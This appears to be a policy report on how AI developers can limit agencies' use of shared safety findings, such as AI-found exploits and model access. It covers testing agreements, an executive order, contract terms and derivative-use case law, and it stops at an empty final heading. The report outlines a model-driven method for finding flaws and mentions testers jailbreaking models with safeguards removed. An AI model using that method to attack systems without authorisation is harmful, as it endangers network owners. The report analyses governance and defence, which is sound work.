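# Information barriers and purpose limits for AI safety findings shared with security agencies

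## What is shared with security agencies, and what could limit its use

AI developers test their models before release, partly to learn what harm the models could do, and share some of their findings with governments, which use them to prepare defences. But some of the agencies that receive these findings also break into foreign computer networks, and findings that help protect a network often help attack one. A developer or researcher who shares such findings may want assurance about what happens to them.

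Tests that Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, ran in early 2026 show why that assurance is hard to get. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team gave an unreleased model a program's source code, in a computing environment cut off from the internet, and asked it to find a security flaw. When the model found one, it wrote a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem and an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. The team found flaws this way in every major operating system and web browser. In the operating system FreeBSD, the model's exploit gave full control of a machine to someone who had not logged in.

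FreeBSD's maintainers want that report because it helps them find the faulty code and check that a repair works. Anyone hoping to break into FreeBSD machines wants it too, and doesn't need to develop a repair. Time matters to both groups, and when Carlini and colleagues published, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the team had found. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that even after a fix is released, attackers keep exploiting unpatched machines and can use the patch itself to find the bug.

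Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, which made the model better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them. So a developer cannot simply share the defensive skill without the offensive one.

A safety finding is anything learned by testing or studying an AI system that bears on the harm it could do, from a one-line risk rating to a working attack. A finding may include an attack method, meaning the steps, prompts, code or exploit that let someone else reproduce the harm. The FreeBSD report includes one, while a 'statement such as "This model can take over common servers" does not.

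### The agencies

In the United States, the civilian point of contact between AI companies and the government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that also sets civilian encryption standards. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI is industry's primary contact for testing and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

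The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and hacks foreign networks. It also protects the government's own classified and military systems. President Trump gave it a formal role in AI testing in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which systems count as covered frontier models, which are models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The order also invites the developers of these models to give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners get it. The agency wants broader access. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

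US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, shares a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland, with the NSA. General Paul Nakasone was running both organizations when the NSA set up its AI Security Center (Defense Daily, *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*).

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and helps companies protect power, water and similar services. It has no espionage mission. (The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is also abbreviated CISA.) In April 2026, the NSA and CAISI had Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws, but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). This is surprising given CISA's defensive role.

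Britain, by contrast, tests models through the AI Security Institute, a government body outside the intelligence services. The institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the public and industry on cyber defence and is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency and the NSA's counterpart. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* refers to NCSC staff as colleagues and mentions a joint publication.

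The risk of misuse depends more on what a person does than on who employs them. Testing staff are government employees or contractors who evaluate AI models, while operational units are parts of government that carry out espionage, hacking or military operations. The NSA has both. CAISI has only testing staff, but evaluators from across government may join its tests, and the NSA belongs to TRAINS, a task force of experts from other agencies that CAISI convenes. NSA staff may therefore read a developer's results even if the developer deals only with CAISI.

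### The four things that pass to government

Access to a model is the most powerful of them. According to Defense One, this can mean using the model through a service that the company controls, running a copy inside a government environment, or using it to test the security of classified networks. A company that hosts the model can watch for misuse and close an account, but it loses most of that control once a copy runs on a classified network. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions because they can learn little about how well a model hacks if it refuses to, but an attacker would choose them too. An agency can use such a model defensively, to find security holes in the government's own systems, or offensively, to find them in someone else's. The NSA has reportedly been trying Mythos for both.

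Test results are less directly useful to an attacker. The AI Security Institute built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would beat a well-defended system. A network owner can learn from these results that neglected systems are in danger and should be secured first, while a hacking unit can learn which model is worth having and what kind of target it suits. A success rate alone is not enough to break into a network, but the detailed records behind it, including the commands the model ran, could help someone do so.

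Companies also share the flaws themselves. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government, which quickly used the findings for defense. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office warned of the discoveries, while the NSA urged operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The offensive use would be to read other people's messages, which is a large part of the NSA's work. A government that holds an unfixed software flaw must decide whether to disclose it for repair or keep it secret for its own use, a choice called an equities decision.

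The June order will probably bring more such flaws together in one place, because it also provides for a clearinghouse of AI-related vulnerabilities, run by the Treasury with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse could speed up warnings, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that concentrating sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems may also attract attackers.

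The last of the four is the knowledge held by the developer's staff, which is the hardest to track. Carlini and colleagues had the model rank each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw, started separate copies on the most promising files, and asked a final copy whether each reported bug was real and interesting. An engineer could easily explain this method in an informal conversation. Testing staff could use it to build better evaluations, and an operational unit could use it to break into more systems with whatever model it already has. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the voluntary scheme to face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of their own attack tests, so such conversations are likely to become more common.

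### What each side wants

The agencies' first argument is that defenders who learn of a new capability before its release can patch and harden systems in advance instead of cleaning up afterwards. Developers accept this argument. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to give Mythos Preview first to large technology companies and maintainers of critical software, so that they could fix flaws before similar models spread.

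Agencies also argue that offensive skill informs defence, since people who break systems know which weaknesses matter. Cryptographers work on much the same principle. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement that systems earn trust "by surviving repeated attempts to break them". The NSA has a great deal of offensive skill. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to attack-test the top models. That claim is too strong, given CAISI's 40-odd evaluations, but it is more plausible for codebreaking, where the NSA has decades of practice and a very large staff.

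The opposite worry is that a researcher will report a flaw to get it fixed, and an agency will use it in an operation instead, leaving it open for others to find. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), who works on privacy and security, asks whether the NSA already knew of the cryptographic weaknesses and kept them secret in order to exploit them. Soghoian offers no evidence that it did and says that only people with access to classified information could tell. Soghoian objects to who decides whether such flaws are disclosed, arguing that the government's equities process leans toward secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

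Anthropic has discussed Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials and supports most military uses of its models, so it would be wrong to describe developers as opposed to offensive work in general. Many researchers would set different limits, but they and the companies can both object to a change of purpose they were not told about.

In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside the agency and publish what it could. He cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings.

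### Purpose limits, information barriers and how to judge them

A purpose limit is a rule on what a recipient may use information for. In a contract or memorandum, it takes the form of a use restriction. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company sought such a limit for its models in talks with the Defense Department. It asked for two exceptions to otherwise lawful use: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

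An information barrier works earlier than a purpose limit, by separating people, systems or organisations so that information does not reach those who would use it for another purpose. A hacking unit would never receive the report, whereas under a purpose limit it may have the report but must not act on it. Neither measure reliably prevents derivative use, which is the use of what someone learned from protected information rather than the information itself. For example, an analyst who has read about one flaw in a file-sharing service may look for similar flaws, even if no copy of the report leaves secure storage.

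The protections that a developer or researcher could ask for are these:

- use restrictions in testing agreements
- withholding the attack method and sharing only the conclusion
- choosing a civilian agency as the recipient
- separating testing staff from operational units
- limits on use written into statute
- a formal process for equities decisions
- oversight by inspectors general and Congress
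- public reporting by agencies and companies

Three tests apply to each of them.

A statute that limits how agencies use shared findings is binding, and a contract may be. A memorandum of understanding, a written agreement between a government body and another party, often creates no duties that a court will enforce. A promise made by CAISI also may not bind another agency whose staff attended the test.

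If an agency breached a limit on how it may use a finding, the developer would usually not find out, because hacking operations are secret. If an operation did come to light, the agency could say that its own people had found the flaw. That would be hard to refute, because two companies have just separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within months of each other. Outsiders also have little to check against. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had still not published its August framework for testing models. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* points out that developers may not learn how the NSA has rated their models. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know about the cryptographic findings have had to promise secrecy.

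If an agency breaches a limit on how it uses shared findings, a court could rule against it, Congress could cut its funding, or developers could stop sharing. Developers can stop because the testing scheme is voluntary, but that threat is weaker if the agency can get models elsewhere. Cyber Command is building its systems to switch between models from any maker, and its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that this could include an open-source Chinese one. Developers can also face consequences for insisting on limits. After Anthropic held out for its two exceptions, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

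## Use restrictions in government AI testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. These were the first testing agreements between AI developers and the US government. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and study their capabilities and risks with the company. It would also suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. NIST mentioned no limit on what else the government could do with the results. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

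The US institute received test results on an Anthropic model two months before Anthropic signed its own testing agreement there. Britain's institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024 and, as MeriTalk reported, shared the results with the US institute under a memorandum between the two. Anthropic knew about the sharing and announced it itself. A developer that negotiates a use restriction with one government also needs to ask where that government sends its results.

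The arrangement has helped defenders. In September 2025 NIST said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both made security improvements as a result of research CAISI carried out with the British institute.

In May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 AI policy programme. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying these two partnerships "reflect updated MOUs", so they are still memoranda of understanding. NIST did not say which terms had changed or what legal form the three new agreements take.

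NIST says the purpose of the agreements is to support voluntary product improvements and give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and of the state of international competition in AI. Foreign competition interests intelligence agencies at least as much as safety testers, so a purpose limit based on this description would exclude very few uses. NIST adds that the agreements are flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. Testers need that flexibility because they can't predict what the next model will do, but a purpose limit restricts little if one side can reinterpret it along the way.

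According to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, the memoranda give CAISI privileged access to models, and CAISI shares its evaluation results in confidence so that companies can improve safeguards and evaluators can improve their methods. This stated purpose is the closest thing to a purpose limit in NIST's public descriptions, but it does not rule out other uses of the results.

The companies also waive their terms of service so that CAISI can jailbreak the models, meaning get around their safeguards. For most customers, these terms are the use restriction, and they typically forbid breaking into other people's systems. Testers need the waiver for the same reason they need versions with reduced safeguards, but someone then has to write a narrower restriction to replace the waived terms, and no published document contains one.

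The agreements also support testing in classified environments. A developer's staff may then need security clearances to read the results of tests on their own model. Staff who can't read the results would have trouble telling whether someone had misused them.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes plans to develop shared datasets and workflows with CAISI to test models for misuse and unexpected behaviour. Microsoft's agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute covers high-risk capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. Microsoft says the purpose is to reduce risks to national security and public safety. The blog post mentions no restriction on use in either country, though it may have left one out.

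### Evaluators from other agencies

Evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) task force, which includes the NSA. Members jointly assess risks and conduct red-teaming (attack tests) in fields that include cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

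One of NIST's goals for TRAINS, set out in March, is to distribute findings to partners in the national security community "for use in their mission space". That use might be harmless, such as CISA warning a power company, and the findings might be summary ratings rather than working exploits. But the NSA's mission includes breaking into foreign networks, and NIST's wording lets each recipient decide how to use the findings, which a purpose limit would prevent.

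A memorandum restricting CAISI to safety testing might not bind an NSA evaluator who joined the test, because the NSA hasn't signed it. To fix this, CAISI could have each visiting evaluator and their home agency sign the same terms before the test begins, but NIST's descriptions of TRAINS mention no such step. Even if both signed, the evaluator would return to the NSA and report to managers who have other uses for the results.

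### Executive Order 14409, section 3

The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for terms on use. Section 3 covers pre-release testing.

Section 3(a) creates a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may therefore not know in advance whether a model will qualify. The NSA's director can hardly rate a model without its hacking results, so the clause also makes it hard to keep those results from the agency.

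Under section 3(b), officials design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can first ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the government gets 30 days of early access, subject to appropriate "protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements" and rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together.

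The word "use" is the only sign of a purpose limit in the section. It may refer only to the use of a company's intellectual property, because it comes right after that phrase in a long list. Even a rule allowing any official use would satisfy the wording. The order says that trusted partners' early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but it gives no purpose for the government's own access.

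The requirement also applies only to access to covered frontier models, which is just part of what developers hand over. A developer that asks whether its model qualifies will probably have to share test results or access before anyone has designated the model. The order sets no use terms for that stage or for the clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse's listed tasks are defensive: coordinating scans, checking flaws, and getting patches made and distributed. But the order doesn't forbid member agencies from using what they see there for other purposes. It also doesn't require the government to delete its copy of a model when the 30 days are up.

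Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, so a developer can in principle refuse to take part until it gets satisfactory terms.

A developer could not sue under the order if the terms never arrived, because section 5(c) denies everyone a right enforceable against the United States, its agencies or its employees. Section 5(a) says the order does not impair the powers that agencies already have by law, so it does not reduce the NSA's authority to spy. Both provisions are standard in executive orders. Neither prevents a developer from signing a separate contract that creates enforceable rights, and a developer that cares about use restrictions would want one.

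### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The White House completed the framework by its deadline in early August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, and the final version should include the terms on use and nondisclosure. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

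In Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, people briefed on the meetings said the government would store models in high-security environments during the 30-day review and keep detailed logs of who opened them. Officials from various parts of the administration would review the models. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. If such a model still had its release safeguards on, it would be less dangerous than the versions CAISI often tests.

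Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, without saying whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes it to mean the company's own staff, who would lose some or all use of their unreleased model while the government evaluated it. The Axios sentence could equally refer to government employees, since it appears beside the rules on storage and logging. Only a limit on government employees would be an information barrier, which might keep a model away from an operational unit.

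In either case, the logs could show that someone from an operational unit had opened a model, but not what an authorized tester later did with the results. The developer learns nothing from the logs unless the government shares them.

It isn't clear what the companies have accepted. Nolan writes that those at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. The companies had marked up a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version at the meeting, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. They may therefore not have the wording, which a company would need to quote if it thought an agency had broken a use restriction.

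The same report says that companies still didn't know how to engage the government, who would review or have access to models, or which models the framework covered. The White House said it was still working with industry to implement the framework. It had not published the text by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed other unknowns, including whether the framework bars sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could conflict with the developers' separate arrangements with Britain.

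No term from the framework governing use has become public. The best-documented case of the government handling a release under the order predates the framework. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners in June at the government's request and got approval for a broad launch in July. OpenAI disclosed the limits on its release but said nothing about limits on what the government could do with the model in the meantime.

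### Memoranda, research agreements and contracts

How well a use restriction protects a developer depends partly on the kind of document that contains it. A memorandum usually offers the least protection. If CAISI broke a restriction in a non-binding memorandum, the developer could complain and stop sharing models, but it could not win damages. Whatever the parties have signed, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. But only prosecutors can bring such a case, and the act covers disclosure rather than use, so an analyst who read an exploit and built a similar one for the same agency might not have disclosed anything.

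A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) offers stronger protection. Congress created CRADAs in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 to let federal laboratories do research with outside partners. The laboratory may contribute staff and equipment but not money. The law forbids it to disclose the partner's confidential commercial information, and a partner can also sue if the government breaches the agreement. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government, held that the Air Force had breached a CRADA by disclosing a company's proprietary data.

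When a partner's employees invent something under a CRADA, the partner can keep the rights, but the government normally gets a licence to use the invention for research or other government purposes. This is a drawback for a developer worried about offensive use. The licence covers inventions rather than everything the laboratory learns, but the developer would still want to exclude attack methods from it explicitly.

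CAISI already uses CRADAs, mostly with organisations that help it test models. The NIST slides list the evaluation group METR, the research institute RAND and several universities as partners under CRADAs and similar data agreements, which give CAISI access to private benchmarks and proprietary data. More than 290 other organisations have joined through a consortium CRADA. The slides list the leading developers under memoranda instead. An organisation that shares test questions with CAISI may therefore have firmer legal protection than a developer that shares a model capable of taking over servers.

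NIST's *Announcement* describes a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computation between organisations, to research privacy-preserving evaluation. If these technical methods work for large models, testers could run an evaluation without either side seeing everything the other holds, and the developer would have less need to rely on a promise.

A procurement contract, under which the government buys a product or service, gives the seller the most established way to bring a complaint. Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, the seller first submits a claim to the official in charge of the contract, then can appeal to a board or the Court of Federal Claims. The usual remedy is money, as it is for a CRADA. Neither type of agreement offers a ready way to make an agency stop using something, and the government can ask a court to exclude evidence about secret operations.

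Money is also poorly suited to remedying this kind of breach. If an agency keeps a reported flaw open so that it can exploit it, the people most likely to suffer are those whose computers stay vulnerable, and the developer may struggle to prove any loss of its own. An independent researcher usually has even less recourse. A researcher who reports a flaw to a developer, which then passes it to CAISI, is not a party to the developer's agreement with CAISI and probably can't enforce it.

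### OpenAI's contract with the Department of War

The most informative public terms on use come from a contract to supply AI rather than test it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published in February 2026 and updated in March, quotes parts of a contract to run its models in classified environments for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

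The contract lets the department use the models for "all lawful purposes" but excludes some uses, including deliberate surveillance of Americans and directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI says these exclusions would survive a later change in the law because the contract refers to the law as it stands today. The wording it quotes gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which supports that reading. For surveillance, the wording mostly names statutes without saying which version applies, so a government lawyer could argue that later changes to them count.

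OpenAI also reports that the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service, and that supplying them would require a new agreement. This is the clearest public example of a developer excluding a named agency. A similar clause in a testing agreement could stop CAISI from passing a model to the NSA without a new agreement with the developer. But OpenAI paraphrases the exclusion, and the new contract language it quotes just below covers only surveillance. The exclusion may therefore be in an unpublished part of the contract, or it may be an assurance outside it.

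The exclusion also leaves gaps. It may not cover Cyber Command, because that is a military command rather than an intelligence agency, even though it too breaks into foreign networks. The exclusion also applies only to the use of OpenAI's service, so a department employee could still tell a colleague at the NSA what the model was good at.

OpenAI relies less on the wording of its use restrictions than on monitoring how its models are used. It supplies the models only through the cloud, with safety software that it runs itself, and OpenAI engineers and researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. It says it will not supply models with the guardrails off. This is a sensible way to enforce a use restriction, but it's hard to copy in testing, where developers often reduce the safeguards that would detect misuse. A developer could still host the model during a test and keep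 its own logs.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, as with any other contract. That may be too confident, because standard federal purchasing terms require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending, and OpenAI has not published the clause that would let it leave. Even if OpenAI ended the contract, the department would keep what it had already learned.

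### A model use clause

A developer that wanted an effective use restriction would need the agreement to settle at least eight matters. The table lists a possible term for each, along with the closest public equivalent. NIST has not published the text of its agreements with developers, so these equivalents come mainly from OpenAI's contract.

| Element | Possible term | In a public agreement? |
|---|---|---|
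| Permitted purpose | Recipients may use the material only to measure the model's risks, improve its safeguards and repair flaws. They may not use it to gain access to anyone's systems without the owner's consent. | In part. OpenAI's contract allows all lawful purposes, with some exclusions. |
| Named recipients | The agreement lists the offices and roles that may see the material. | In part. OpenAI reports that the department ruled out use by the NSA. |
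| Onward sharing | Anyone else needs the developer's written consent and must sign the same terms first. | No. |
| Derivative use | Recipients may not use an attack method, or a variant they develop from it, in operations. | No. |
| Deletion | Recipients delete models, records and notes within 30 days of the end of testing and certify that they have done so. | No. |
| Audit | An inspector whom both sides accept, with a security clearance, can read the access logs and question staff. | In part. OpenAI monitors use through its own systems and staff. |
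| Notice of breach | The agency tells the developer within 72 hours, through a cleared contact if the details are secret. | No. |
| Remedy | Access ends, and the agency reports any flaw involved to the people who can fix it. | In part. OpenAI says it could end the contract. |

The permitted-purpose clause needs an explicit ban on entering systems without the owner's consent, because an operational unit deciding whether a model suits its next target is also "evaluating" it. Limiting use to "defensive purposes" has the same problem, since Cyber Command uses the phrase "defend forward" for operations inside foreign networks. The ban leaves less to interpretation because it describes an act. An agency might refuse it for that reason, but the developer would then learn of the objection before handing over the model.

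Agreements should name specific offices as recipients rather than whole agencies, since a developer may be willing to help the NSA's defenders but not its hackers. The term on onward sharing would have to apply to every TRAINS evaluator and any foreign institute that receives results. CAISI would find this slow and might reasonably ask for an exception for urgent warnings to network owners. A warning can usually leave out the attack method, so the exception can be narrow.

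The suggested remedy, disclosing the flaw to the maintainers, is less conventional than damages but fits the harm better. Once the maintainers know about the flaw, they can repair it, and an agency that had misused the report would lose most of the benefit. The developer can often make the same disclosure itself if it has kept the right to, so it should refuse any secrecy term that would stop it from reporting a flaw it found.

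A restriction on derivative use is the hardest term to write. Agencies find many flaws on their own, and no agency would agree to give one up because a developer later reported it. The agreement would need an exception for independent discovery, which a dishonest agency could claim every time. The agency could partly address this by lodging a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw it already holds before it opens the developer's report. The fingerprint would not reveal the flaw, but an inspector could later use it to check whether the agency had known of the flaw by that date. This does not help with flaws the agency finds after its staff have read the report, when they may not know where an idea came from.

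## Why limits on knowledge are weaker than limits on data

A safety finding reaches an agency as data, such as a report, a set of test records or a copy of a model. Because the data sits in a computer system, the agency can log who opens it, audit what they search for, and delete every copy when the work ends. These controls do not cover what staff remember after reading the report. A tester who has learned how to make a model find flaws cannot forget the method on request, and thinking about it leaves no log entry. The tester may use it years later without copying any of the report.

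The best-known purpose limit in law applies to data. Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in a way incompatible with them. Britain has its own version of the rule, and *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, guidance from the British data protection regulator (the ICO), notes that the law lists several reuses as compatible. So the limit has exceptions even for data, but a regulator can often check whether an organisation kept to it. A hospital that collects addresses for appointment letters and then uses them for fundraising has to run a query or send a file, and either leaves a trace. Auditors of surveillance databases likewise review analysts' searches. The GDPR covers automated processing and structured files,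 so it mostly doesn't apply to what a hospital clerk remembers.

Even a little knowledge can help an attacker. Suppose one of ten programs contains a flaw that a model can exploit, and a hacking team needs a month to examine each program. If the team searches in random order, it will take an average of five and a half months to find the flaw. If the team learns only which program the developer's model broke into, it needs one month. Its managers also have less reason to cancel the search, because they know there is something to find. The access log for the report would show nothing unusual, because nobody on the team opened it.

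### Derivative use in criminal trials

American courts have tried to limit the use of knowledge for more than a century. The Fifth Amendment lets witnesses refuse to incriminate themselves, but the government can compel them to testify if it grants them immunity. In 1892 the Supreme Court rejected an immunity law that protected only the testimony itself, because investigators could still use the testimony to find other evidence against the witness. A use restriction that covers only a developer's report would also allow this kind of derivative use.

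In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses who had refused to answer a California grand jury's questions argued that they needed immunity from any prosecution for the offences they would describe. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a ban on use and derivative use of their testimony was sufficient. Prosecutors could not even treat the testimony as an "investigatory lead", and if they later charged a witness, they had to prove that their evidence came from a wholly independent source.

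Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, doubted that anyone could enforce this limit. He argued that only the prosecutors could trace how they had reached their evidence, and that even an honest prosecutor could not be certain what hundreds of other employees had done with the testimony. A developer would have less information than Marshall's witness, who at least sees the evidence at trial.

The prosecution of Oliver North tested the rule. North, a White House national security aide, had helped run secret operations to sell arms to Iran and support rebels in Nicaragua. In July 1987, Congress compelled him to testify under immunity on live television. An independent counsel, Lawrence Walsh, was already investigating him. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*, Walsh's team shielded its prosecutors and investigators from the testimony. Before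 North spoke, the team also recorded what potential witnesses knew, which lawyers call "canning" their statements. A jury convicted North on three counts in 1989.

In *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the prosecutors had shielded themselves properly from North's testimony. But it set the convictions aside because many witnesses had followed that testimony and the trial judge had not examined how it affected their own. The court held that refreshing a witness's memory with North's testimony counted as using it, even if what the witness then said was true. At a later hearing, the former national security adviser Robert McFarlane testified that North's words had "colored" his evidence. The Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North* records that Walsh then agreed to dismiss the case.

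The same court also reversed the convictions of North's superior, John Poindexter. North had testified that he could no longer separate his own memories from what he had heard Poindexter tell Congress. The trial judge thought North was lying to protect Poindexter, but the appeals court held that disbelieving North did not prove that his memory was untainted.

*United States v. Allen* (2017) is closer to the situation of a developer dealing with several agencies. British regulators had compelled two London bankers, Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, to testify about the manipulation of an interest rate. The US Justice Department was investigating the same conduct, and the two authorities agreed on a "wall" between their investigations. But the British regulators gave the testimony to the bankers' former colleague Paul Robson as part of a separate case against him. Robson took about five pages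 of notes and stored the papers in his attic, but he could still draw on what he had read when he later became an important witness for the American prosecutors. The Second Circuit appeals court reversed both bankers' convictions because the government had not shown that reading the testimony left Robson's evidence unaffected.

These cases are evidence that non-use is hard to prove, but weaker evidence that misuse is common. Chief Judge Patricia Wald, dissenting in North's case, pointed out that his lawyers had not identified a single piece of tainted testimony. North won because the government had to prove that its witnesses had not used what they heard. In a dispute over a hacking operation, the developer would normally have to prove that the agency had used the developer's finding, and would probably lose for lack of evidence.

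A testing agreement could reverse that burden. An agency that exploited a flaw after reading a developer's report on it would be presumed to have learned of the flaw from the report, unless it had a dated record of finding the flaw first. Such a record, like the cryptographic fingerprint suggested earlier, would serve the same purpose as a canned statement. An agency could object, as Wald did to the standard in North's case, that this makes it almost impossible to act after exposure, even on its own honest work. The agency would also need to know what counts as use. American appeals courts disagree about whether a prosecutor may let compelled testimony influence strategy, such as which questions to ask, if all the evidence comes from elsewhere. For a hacking unit, the equivalent is deciding which program to examine, so the agreement should address that explicitly.

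### Trade secrets and clean rooms

Employers face a similar problem when someone leaves for a competitor. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business and knew its pricing and marketing plans for 1995. In late 1994 he accepted a senior job at Quaker, which made the rival sports drink Gatorade. He had signed confidentiality agreements with both companies and promised to consult Quaker's lawyers if a decision might involve PepsiCo's secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order keeping him out of the job through May 1995. It agreed that he would inevitably rely on PepsiCo's plans unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information".

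Under this reasoning, known as the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a promise is inadequate when the new job requires the knowledge it covers. The court also relied on the trial judge's finding that Redmond, whose word would be the only practical check, had been dishonest about his move. It did not suggest that everyone who joins a competitor poses the same danger. The doctrine has had limited reach since, and California's courts reject it because it restricts freedom to change jobs.

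The order let Redmond start at Quaker after about five and a half months but permanently barred him from revealing PepsiCo's secrets. A testing agreement could similarly bar testers from operational work for a cooling-off period and impose a permanent duty of secrecy.

Patent courts have a test for setting the terms of such a period. A lawyer who reads a rival company's secret technical documents during a lawsuit might later draw on them when drafting patents, so a court may bar the lawyer from that work for a time. *The Federal Circuit Issued New Standards for Application of Patent Prosecution Bar* (2010) quotes the test, which requires that the information that triggers the bar, the activities it covers, its length and its subject matter "reasonably reflect the risk". By that standard, a tester who saw only a success rate shouldn't face the same bar as one who wrote the exploit.

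Clean-room software design avoids the problem of memory by controlling who learns what. One team studies an existing program and writes a description of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from that description. Phoenix Technologies used this method in the 1980s to make a compatible version of the start-up software in IBM's personal computer. If the owner of the original sues for copying, the company can show that its programmers had no access to the code.

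Clean rooms are a strong precedent for keeping operational units away from findings, but a weaker one for sharing summaries with them. Copyright protects how a programmer wrote the code rather than what the code does, so one team can safely give the other a description of what it does. An attack method, however, is dangerous because of what it does. A clear description of how the FreeBSD exploit works could let a skilled team write its own version without seeing the code. A clean room for safety findings would therefore have to hold back the method as well as the code.

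### How team size and staff moves change the risk

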